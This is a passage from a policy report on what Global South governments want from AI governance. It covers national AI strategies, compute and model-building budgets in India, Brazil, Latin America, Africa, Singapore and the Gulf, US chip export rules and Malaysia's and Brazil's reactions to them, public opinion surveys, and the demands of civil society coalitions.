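African countries stay closer to their regional strategy than European ones do. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the AU's strategy as a template. This cannot fully explain the similarity, since Rwanda approved its policy in 2023, a year before the AU adopted its strategy. Shared advisers may be another reason. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support to the AU. According to Cai and Guan, it also helped Costa Rica and Uruguay, as did the EU and the Latin American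 development bank CAF. Counting similar strategies therefore overstates the evidence that governments want the same things.

### What six strategies commit to

The African Union, India, Brazil, Kenya, Vietnam and Rwanda differ widely in size and wealth, and Rwanda is on the UN's list of least developed countries. They differ most in computing power.

The African Union's AI strategy starts from the continent's shortage of computing infrastructure. Africa has 15% of the world's people but had only 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and it meets about a tenth of its own demand for them. Power cuts are common in most African countries. The AU calls for investment in computing and cloud services, but the actions it lists are mostly preliminary, such as research on what infrastructure AI needs and forums to encourage investors. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, according to the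 OECD.

India is much further along. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the budget as more than 103 billion rupees. One of the mission's seven parts is affordable shared computing. Cai and Guan report that more than 38,000 chips have been deployed.

Brazil plans to spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) on AI between 2024 and 2028, with an emphasis on high-performance computing, public services and inclusion. Vietnam's 2021 strategy calls for at least three national centres for big data and high-performance computing.

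For Kenya, the trade site AlgeriaTech reports a commitment of about $1.14 billion over five years. That would be around $20 per person, about the same as in Brazil's plan, although Brazil's average income is several times higher. The figure probably includes money that Kenya hopes to get from donors and companies.

Rwanda has about three data centres. The only sum Cai and Guan give for Rwanda is a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation to expand the use of AI in health, farming and education. If Rwanda relies on such funding, donors' interests may influence which projects go ahead.

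The AU gives data almost as much space as compute. It says a handful of companies hold most data about Africans, while African governments and firms keep much of their own data closed or lack the means to manage it. It recommends national data strategies, regional data pools, common standards for sharing and laws to protect personal data. The G77 asked for the same mix of access and control in 2026. India has a more concrete measure in AIKosh, a platform that provides datasets and models.

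Governments set their most precise AI targets for skills. Ghana wants 10,000 senior AI researchers by 2035 and Egypt wants 30,000 AI professionals by 2030. Thailand proposed training 10 million AI users, 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers within two years. Togo, a least developed country, has pledged to train 50,000 people a year, according to African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025), though its government was still writing its AI strategy at the end of 2025.

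The AU sets no such targets in its chapter on skills but covers more kinds of people. It wants training for teachers, judges, journalists, diplomats, unemployed graduates and people who left school early. Some of these groups have little to do with building AI, but judges need to know when to distrust machine-generated evidence, and diplomats need to follow negotiations on AI rules. African participation in global AI governance is one of the AU's fifteen action areas, so training diplomats, at least, is closely linked to gaining a say in the rules.

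### Local models and frontier models

Several governments want models in their own languages. The magazine Diplomatic Courier reports that Nigeria and Rwanda are developing models that include local languages. Egypt's 2025 strategy includes a planned national large language model in Arabic. The AU wants investment in software that can process African languages, and warns that generative models trained mainly in English threaten the continent's linguistic diversity.

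Middle-income countries could probably afford to train a usable language model below the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimated the costs for Brazil and Mexico, using two generations of Nvidia chips and training periods of 90 and 150 days. It found that both countries could afford such a model, and that training for longer would reduce their need for the newest chips. It therefore advised such countries not to pursue frontier models, though their governments may disagree.

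None of the six strategies includes a plan to train a frontier model, and Cai and Guan report no such plan in the other Southern strategies they discuss. They describe the national programmes of India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Egypt as attempts to build a minimum of independent capability and bargain better with foreign suppliers, rather than to catch up with the leaders in the short term. Vietnam aims to be among the world's top 50 countries in AI by 2030, which suggests it is not trying to reach the frontier.

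India and Saudi Arabia come closest to building frontier models. One of the IndiaAI Mission's seven parts funds foundation models, but the Mission's entire five-year budget is little more than the forecast cost of one frontier training run in 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls India's programme "deployment-led". It lists Sarvam's models for Indian languages and a supercomputer with UAE financing, and notes that India still depends on foreign capital and chips.

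Saudi Arabia has more money. In May 2025 its sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, a company that covers data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Cai and Guan cite media reports of a planned infrastructure project worth up to $100 billion, which would pay for many frontier training runs. But they think the country wants to become a regional computing hub, and a hub can make money by renting capacity to other developers. To build a frontier model, Saudi Arabia would need little more than a change of plan and enough engineers, so it might value a licence even though its stated aim doesn't require one.

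A government may be interested in frontier models even if its strategy includes no plans to train them. Its finance ministry may have cut anything unaffordable before publication, or the government may only want to keep the right to train them later, which it has no reason to put in a list of things to do. India's claim to that right at the UN is better evidence that it wants to keep the right than the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

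National ambitions are also growing. Egypt's first strategy focused on adopting AI, while its second, from January 2025, focuses on "sovereign AI" and tools that Egyptians build from local data. If other governments follow, late entrants to AI will have greater ambitions by 2027, when a treaty might be signed, than they had in 2021. A capability threshold might eventually cover national projects such as Egypt's Arabic model.

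### Why one list of priorities misleads

Cai and Guan argue that no state matches the average of the national strategies, which would be a country that wants some compute, some data and a good deal of training. They group countries in the Global South by what each can do and what it wants from AI governance.

The classification grades each country's capability as weak, medium or medium-high, based on indicators of infrastructure, research, capital, talent and institutions. It has no "high" grade because no country in its definition of the Global South comes near the United States or China across the board. Orientation is based on strategies, bills, budgets and partnerships. Combining capability and orientation gives four types.

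| Type | Countries in their table | Data centres | People online | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal | 3–28 | 32–72% | Better farming, health, schools and services |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam | 42–198 | 67–98% | Flexibility between outside powers, through voluntary regional rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, UAE | 13–296 | 65–100% | Autonomy, industry and influence over the rules |
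| External-embedding | Cambodia, Costa Rica, Fiji, Uruguay | 10–12, without Fiji | 68–92% | Workable rules and systems, with outside help |

The same request can mean different things in different countries. Compute for Rwanda, where fewer than a third of people are online, might mean a shared cluster for a university and a few ministries, along with the electricity to run it. For the UAE, it means an export industry. An official in Fiji, which uses AI for disaster warnings but has no separate AI strategy, might care more about contracts than chips. Cai and Guan say such states need systems that are "usable, maintainable, and exitable", so that they can change supplier without starting again.

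They therefore expect Southern countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues rather than form a united bloc on AI. Their examples are affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages, and AI for public services.

The classification uses the number of data centres to measure AI capacity, which is crude because a small server room counts the same as a giant campus. Cai and Guan give China around 369 data centres and Germany about 500, although China has the world's second-largest share of AI compute. They also rely on the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which awards points for policy documents. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capability but ranks 86th in the world for innovation, so some of its measured capability consists only of policy documents.

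Cai and Guan put Uruguay in their weakest group for capability and South Africa and Mexico in their strongest, even though Uruguay ranks 55th in the readiness index, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th). Size and diplomatic weight seem to matter more in this grouping than the indicators. Cai and Guan warn that their types overlap and that they cover only about 22 of the more than 150 economies in the Global South.

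China is missing from the four types, although it negotiates alongside the G77. The omission makes sense analytically, since its position differs from that of every country on the list. It also lets researchers at a Chinese university discuss the South's divided interests without asking where China's interests differ from the rest.

### The types against the six strategies

The four types should predict what a government puts in its strategy. For the six strategies they do so only in part.

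| Strategy | Type | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Development-first | Farming, health and education are priority sectors | Wants African investment to secure "sovereign AI capabilities" |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | Its own foundation models and shared compute | Much of the programme is about public services |
| Brazil | Sovereignty-shaping | A large budget and its own AI bill | Public services and inclusion are central |
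| Kenya | Development-first | Builds on mobile payments and digital government | Objects to data colonialism and wants to lead Africa |
| Vietnam | Rule-balancing | Belongs to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, which prefers voluntary rules | Stresses promotion of AI over regulation, and national computing centres |
| Rwanda | Development-first | Pilots in health, farming and education | Wants to be a continental hub |

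India fits best because its strategy has the elements that Cai and Guan associate with sovereignty, and it has the market to make them credible. Indian and Rwandan officials would still both describe AI as a way to improve clinics and schools, but India, unlike Rwanda, also plans to build the models.

Brazil fits less well because, apart from its budget, its plan looks much like that of a development-first state. It is a sovereignty-shaping state mostly because of its legislation and diplomacy, including a bill the Senate passed in December 2024 and its presidency of the G20 that year.

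Kenya is the hardest country to classify. Cai and Guan put states with prominent claims to sovereignty, few resources and heavy dependence on outside templates in the external-embedding group. Kenya's complaint about data colonialism is a sovereignty claim, and its resources are limited, but it also has a successful payments industry and a strategy closely tied to it. Classifying Kenya as development-first is a reasonable compromise, though the label hides Kenya's objection to the terms on which foreign companies operate, the part of its strategy most relevant to a negotiation.

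Vietnam's label largely reflects the approach of its neighbours in ASEAN, which works through voluntary guidelines because members as different as Singapore and Cambodia could not agree on strict common rules. Vietnam's own strategy is closer to an industrial plan.

A government's capability predicts how much it can spend on AI better than its orientation predicts its stated goals. Nearly every government wants AI to improve public services, and most would like to depend less on foreigners. Rich or populous states can pursue that independence by building a national model or a data-centre industry, while poor states can only list it as a goal.

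Licence holders would therefore have to make several different offers. Money for power, connectivity and training would match most of what the development-first states put in their strategies. Vietnam and its neighbours would probably want duties light enough for their own industries to bear, and terms that do not force them to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. A small state such as Fiji would need help with contracts and testing before it could use most other offers.

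The sovereignty-shaping states would be the most difficult, and they would want different things. India and Brazil have focused mostly on influencing rules, so they might insist on a vote over the thresholds. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have invested in infrastructure, and would want to know whether their data centres could still import advanced chips and host other developers' training runs.

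## What governments buy, build and fund

India promised its IndiaAI Mission about $1.25 billion over five years, but spent only 192.5 million rupees (about $2.3 million) in the first year. Budgets, contracts and chip orders show which of the goals in a government's strategy it has paid for.

### India's shared chips and home-built models

Financial Express, in *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), published the Mission's five-year budget by component.

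| Component | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | 4,563 | 44% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

India allocates five times as much to compute as to skills, although the G77 asked for local capacity in all six of its 2026 statements and mentioned compute in only two. The real gap is smaller, because India also pays for schools and universities from other budgets.

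Private companies own the shared chips and rent them out, and the Mission pays part of the rent for start-ups, researchers and public bodies, as its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, explained in The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026). Users pay about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. India's Press Information Bureau, in *Democratising AI in India* (2026), said this was nearly a third of the average price worldwide. The pool grew from 38,000 chips in December 2025 to more than 45,000 in June 2026, and Singh hoped for 100,000 by the end of the year.

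The Mission's own projects seem to need only a small part of this capacity. By August 2026 it had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million chip-hours in total, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 chips could supply that in about ten days. That total may leave out chips that the Mission allotted directly to model builders, and the chips' owners can rent spare capacity to other customers. Still, Financial Express cites a recent report that nearly 80% of the chips are unused.

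The research firm Rhodium Group says demand is weak because Indian IT companies prefer global cloud services, few start-ups train models, and most of the AI products Indians use run on foreign servers. Cheap compute has not yet attracted many new users. Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March, more than start-ups and small firms (46) or researchers (27), according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

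Spending has also been slow. The government budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for the Mission in the year to March 2026, cut that to 800 crore, and set aside 1,000 crore for the following year. Even if it spends all of this, it will have spent about 18% of the promised sum after three of the five years.

The Mission has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, of which 12 are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. In late 2026 the IT ministry unveiled three finished models. EKA-1, by the Bengaluru company Soket AI, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, by ZenteiQ, are much smaller. The ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, recommended the models for companies that want to run AI on machines with no outside connection, which suits a bank or a defence supplier.

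By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so EKA-1 needed at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about twelve times the minimum for Our World in Data's list of large models, but roughly a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations that American regulators set in January 2025 as the threshold for the most advanced models. India has shown that its companies can train useful models from scratch, though at a scale far below the frontier.

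Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argued that compute gets cheaper every year without Indian subsidies, while good data in India's many languages will not be produced unless somebody pays for it. Only 2% of the mission's budget goes to datasets, which supports his complaint about balance. His argument is weaker on access to compute, because falling prices are little help to a country that cannot get an export licence for the chips.

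### Brazil, Latam-GPT, Africa and SEA-LION

Brazil's national AI plan has a larger announced total, 23 billion reais, but more than half of it is credit that borrowers must repay. Nearly 14 billion reais is for innovation in companies and about 6 billion is for infrastructure and research, including a supercomputer that the government wanted to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Climate scientists and oil engineers could use such a machine as well as language model developers, so buying it would not by itself show that the government is interested in training frontier models.

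A year into the plan, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said Brazil had 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of the world's computing power. In Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), a session report, he said Brazil needed access to computing power but not necessarily its own capacity. He proposed an alliance modelled on Gavi, which pools countries' demand for vaccines and buys in bulk. One group would raise the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would share out the purchases.

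Latam-GPT, a regional model led by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, shows that a government can get a model for little money by adapting an existing one. CENIA launched it in February 2026 after spending about $550,000, mostly from its own funds and the development bank CAF. The team used rented cloud computers to train Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 further on Latin American text. They wanted a model with knowledge of the region's history, law and ways of speaking, and they offered it to universities and public agencies to build on.

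In June 2025, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, said Africa had fewer than 1,000 GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact the Role of International Cooperation* (2025). The figure probably leaves out some private machines, but its order of magnitude explains why one company's plans matter so much. Cassava Technologies, a private group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. It planned about 12,000 across five countries, at a reported cost of up to $720 million, and meant to rent them to African companies, researchers and governments.

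Public money on the continent comes in much smaller amounts. A Canadian official at the same forum described $10 million from Canada and Britain for a network to widen access to compute. At around $30,000 each, that would buy a few hundred chips, with nothing left for servers, electricity or staff. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, explained why many governments spend on language and data before chips. She said that if AI comes to hold the world's knowledge and her region is missing from it, people looking back in twenty years will conclude that it never existed.

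Even Singapore, a rich country, now pays to adapt language models to its region and leaves the expensive general training to others. In December 2023 it announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a national language-model programme built around SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, the state-backed programme that makes them, trained the first versions from scratch, with three billion and seven billion parameters. It later found that adapting stronger open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba worked better. Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, then built an Indonesian model on SEA-LION.

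| Project | Money | Chips | Purpose | Produced or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years, mostly unspent | 45,000 in a shared, privately owned pool | Cheap compute, Indian models | 3 models unveiled together in late 2026, 62 prototypes, 20 tools in public use |
| Brazil's AI plan | 23 billion reais, over half of it credit | A top-five supercomputer, promised | Company innovation, research, public services | Mostly promises so far |
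| Latam-GPT | About $550,000 | Rented | A model that knows Latin America | Model launched February 2026 |
| Cassava (Africa) | Up to $720 million, private | 3,000, then about 12,000, planned | Compute for rent | Announced 2025 |
| SEA-LION | S$70 million programme | Rented for the first versions | Southeast Asian languages | Several generations of models, reused in Indonesia |

The funding in the table, including Cassava's private money, totals less than $7 billion. Brazil's plan accounts for about two-thirds of that, and none of the total pays for a frontier model.

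### What the Gulf states obtained

The Gulf monarchies are late entrants that could pay for frontier training, so their choices are more informative. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI, the first large tenant, is to use a one-gigawatt site there called Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has signed up American chip makers and American tenants for its own data centres.

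The two states mostly got a hosting business. They own land, buildings and power plants and earn rent, but they don't own the models that run there and can't use a tenant's chips for national projects. HUMAIN and G42 also wanted their own chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is enough for serious training, though other customers would compete for the same machines.

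The Gulf funds have also bought shares in AI developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Qatar's sovereign fund in Anthropic and HUMAIN in xAI. These minority stakes are the closest the Global South has come to a share in frontier development. They bring a financial return and perhaps early information, but they don't let the investors decide which models the companies train or who may use them.

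The UAE also funds models below the frontier, including the Falcon series, which its researchers trained from scratch, and K2 Think, which they built on Alibaba's Qwen. It would not need to do this if it only wanted to host data centres. It also wants engineers who can train models, and perhaps the option to build more advanced ones.

The United States still controls the supply of advanced chips. Under current rules, companies need a licence to send them to the UAE unless only preapproved organisations take part in the transaction, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). G42 and HUMAIN cannot plan a frontier laboratory without American consent, and a plan to compete with OpenAI would not help them get it. They may have decided to host because they preferred to, or only because they had no other option.

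### Open-weight models underneath

Latam-GPT, the later versions of SEA-LION and K2 Think all start from parameters that other developers published. Akshita Singh reports in *India's AI compute race* that many Indian start-ups likewise aim to adapt existing open models for a particular business. Kanishk Agrawal, the technology chief of Judge Group India, told her that his company uses chips mostly for fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) and for running models. Building a model from scratch takes more computing power and good data than many start-ups can find.

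National AI projects increasingly build on Chinese models. In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using Meta's and Google's models for earlier versions. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot and open models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and chatbot use is a poor measure of how many African developers have downloaded the weights, but the estimate is one of the few comparisons across regions. Nobody counts most uses of open weights, because a ministry can run Qwen on its own server without reporting it.

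The history of AI Singapore's SEA-LION models is better evidence of the drawbacks of depending on open models. When AI Singapore wanted a different base model, it switched suppliers and repeated the adaptation, and the old versions kept working. A government that rents a closed model has no old version to fall back on. But a country that relies on open models cannot make Alibaba or Meta publish the next one.

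A government that has spent $550,000 adapting a model would have more reason to oppose a treaty clause that kept strong models closed than to seek a licence to train frontier models.

### Rationing chips by country

The United States has come closer than any other state to allocating frontier computing by country. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, while embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between, among them India, Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, could import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, and data-centre operators that met American security conditions could import more.

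The rule also required licences to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models to most of the world. Lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, described its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving those who accepted safety and security measures access to the best American models and the large clusters needed to train them. In outline, the rule was a tiered licensing scheme in which one government set the tiers.

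Most of the rule's provisions were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department said, among other reasons, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No country ever had to keep within a quota. India's shared pool of 38,000 chips would have fitted under the limit, though its private data centres would have used up much of the remainder.

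On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally repealed most of the 2025 rule and put a narrower one into force. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department described the five as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up in China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

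Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for American AI chips if the seller files monthly reports. So Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply and wait. American officials judge each application partly on the buyer country's export controls and cooperation with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a worse classification for other American chips.

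A separate part of the rule covers data centres everywhere. It requires a licence if a site gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of computing power. This is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), a licence can become necessary after the chips have arrived, if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Exporters must also treat a data centre's refusal to disclose who owns its customers as a warning sign.

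The threshold is low. At typical efficiency, 750 H100s running for three months could perform around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice what EKA-1 needed. A low threshold makes sense for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting many modest clusters, but a treaty that used the same number for training licences would cover national language models as well as frontier ones.

### What Malaysia and Brazil asked for

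Malaysia had the most to lose. It approved 350.4 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of it for data centres and cloud services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that a six-month disruption, with a quarter of construction postponed, would cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The loss would be modest nationally but serious for the towns and contractors that depend on the building sites.

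In the government's first response, on 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the rule and promised to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once he had the official requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on television, "We will comply." He pointed out that the big data-centre operators in Malaysia are mostly Western and use the chips themselves.

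On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officers cannot check whether a server has left the country if they don't know it arrived. Any treaty that relied on host states to report their computing clusters would have the same problem and would need sales records from Nvidia or the US government.

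The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents Malaysia as accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere. A fuller account, Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won't Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments*, suggests he was talking mostly about chip manufacturing. He refused restrictions that would stop Chinese and other companies from making semiconductors in Malaysia for their own markets, but he would let Washington require American companies there to send their output to the United States if their investment agreements allow it. He had already told Trump this in Manila.

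Anwar's position reflects Malaysia's trade with both the United States and China. Malaysia's exports to the United States came to 233 billion ringgit in 2025, and Johari cited that trade as the reason to cooperate. Malaysian factories also serve Chinese firms. Neither minister complained that the rule would keep Malaysia from training a frontier model.

Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effects. Brazil's software association, ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, objected that the exemption could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). ABES has a good case, because a Brazilian start-up can rent Amazon's chips in São Paulo as easily as before, but a Brazilian cloud company that wants to compete with Amazon cannot count on getting chips.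 Companies and governments can ask for changes until 19 January 2027.

The Malaysian and Brazilian responses were about trade, investment and equal treatment, partly because they came from trade ministers and a software lobby replying to a trade rule within about two weeks. Nobody asked these governments whether they would accept a permanent limit on the models they may train. But the chip rule affects both ordinary data centres and any future frontier laboratory, and both governments defended the data centres.

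### Wanting and paying

A poor country's budget doesn't show whether it lacks the interest or the money to train frontier models, so a better test is to look at governments that could afford to try but chose something else.

India has budgeted 76,000 crore rupees (about $9 billion) to attract semiconductor factories, more than seven times what it promised the IndiaAI Mission. That money could have paid for several frontier training runs at the price forecast for 2027, though the government would still have needed the chips and the engineers. It put the money into factories and their supply chains, which bring jobs and reduce dependence on imports. Singh told The Indian Express that he wanted India to become the "inferencing capital for the world", which means running models for customers rather than training the most powerful ones. A tax holiday for foreign companies that build data centres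 in India serves the same aim.

None of this contradicts the right India asserted at the UN in September to build its own models, since a country can keep that right without using it now. Compute bought for other reasons would also make it cheaper to build models later, though this is truer of the Gulf's campuses than of India's scattered pool.

Budgets also lag behind events. India settled the Mission's design in early 2024 and Singapore settled its programme in 2023, before open-weight models became good enough to adapt for most purposes and the laboratory heads asked for a slowdown. If a government has changed its mind since then, its spending may not reflect that until 2027 or later.

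The sign to look for in India is how the Mission allocates its chips. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, wants the government to concentrate subsidised chips on a few strong teams because frontier models depend so heavily on scale. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, wants baseline allocations for researchers working on languages and safety. So far the Mission has been closer to Subbarao's approach, providing compute for 237 projects and supporting 20 models.

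## What publics and civil society in the Global South ask for

Ministers who ask the UN for chips, training and a vote claim to speak for their peoples, who might have different priorities. Opinion surveys record what ordinary people think, but only on broad questions. Civil society groups make more detailed demands, which are drafted by only a few dozen organisations.

### Hope and worry in the surveys

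The most representative sample of people in developing countries comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States. It interviewed people in person in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey to reach those without internet access. Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, whether its growing use in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and which governments they trusted to regulate it.

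No more than 30% of people in any country felt more excited than concerned about AI, according to Futurism, and Brazilians were among the most concerned, alongside Americans, Italians and Australians. Many people had little to base an answer on. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 53% of Japanese, the highest share in the survey, according to IT-Online.

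Sidgel (2026), who runs the non-profit Digital Rights Nepal in Kathmandu, wrote in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* that many people in the Global South, including in Nepal, see AI mostly as a tool for generating content and equate it with ChatGPT. If he's right, a survey respondent who feels hopeful about "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot that writes letters. However, when Gallup was preparing AI questions for its 2026 World Poll, many people who knew of AI but didn't use it gave reasoned answers. One Indian respondent explained that AI tools improve with more training data.

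A newer poll found more optimism about AI. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media (2026), Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to make society better on balance, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

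Brazil was among the most worried countries in one survey and among the most hopeful in the other. Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the questions also differed. People can be uneasy about AI in their daily lives and still think it will benefit their country. Public First also found considerable worry. Across all 15 countries, just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

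Ipsos (2026) found a similar mixture in its yearly AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries. Among people under 35, an average of 56% were excited about AI and 52% were nervous about it, so at least 8% felt both. Ipsos also found that attitudes had moved little since 2023.

Ipsos polls mostly online, and online samples in poorer countries over-represent urban, better-educated and higher-income people. These people are the most likely to use AI at work and the least likely to lose a welfare payment or access to a clinic because of a faulty system. Other reports reuse the Ipsos data. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, for example, concludes that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, but its chart relies on Ipsos figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

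Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, checked for part of this bias. Even after they controlled for age and education, people in emerging economies trusted AI more, used it more and reported more benefits from it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. About three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies, according to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*. These controls adjust only for differences among people who answered the survey, so they can't show the opinions of people who never received it, such as some farmers.

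### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pollsters measured trust in regulators more often than demand for regulation. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with a median of 55%. Some Indians may have been reluctant to criticise the government in a face-to-face interview. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the Indian government has public support for running its own AI policy, the right it claimed at the UN in September.

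Public trust in foreign regulators varies across developing countries. Pew Research Center reported that majorities in Nigeria, Indonesia and Kenya trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only about a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. This loosely matches which governments backed the Finland-Norway call in 2026. Kenya signed at the launch and no Latin American leader did, but Nigeria and Indonesia didn't sign then either. Voters who trust the EU would probably not punish their leaders for accepting international rules on AI, but that trust doesn't create demand for such rules.

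The evidence on public demand for regulation is thinner and mixed. The Melbourne researchers found that people in emerging economies were more likely than those in rich ones to consider existing safeguards adequate. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports support for a worldwide framework to regulate AI among respondents to a global survey that included Nigeria and Ghana. Someone could hold both views, for example by trusting the rules at home but wanting others for companies abroad. Even so, people in poorer countries seem less eager for new restrictions than many of the organisations that campaign in their name.

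### What the two coalitions asked for

Two networks of Southern civil society groups took part in the 2026 Dialogue. According to CADE, the Global South Alliance has 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the Global Digital Justice Forum has 45. Each network answered a UN questionnaire in the spring, and they issued a joint statement in July. CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation and one of the members, republished the statement in full.

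On the questionnaire, each group could choose up to four priorities from the seven topics in the Dialogue's mandate. The Forum and the Alliance both chose safe AI, human rights, and the social and economic effects of AI. For its fourth priority, the Forum chose capacity-building and the Alliance chose compatibility between governance approaches. It is surprising that the Alliance left out capacity-building, since the G77 had raised local capacity in all six of its statements, but the Alliance did ask for capacity funding elsewhere in the same document.

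The Alliance's first request was for "red lines", or uses of AI that governments agree to prohibit. In its April submission, it asked the Dialogue to define them and work out how moratoria, or temporary bans, would operate in practice. The joint statement lists remote biometric recognition (such as cameras that identify faces in a crowd), social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The Alliance went further in its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asking how moratoria could cover the development of such systems and their transfer across borders as well as their sale and use. It worried that companies would otherwise test or deploy harmful systems in countries with weaker protections.

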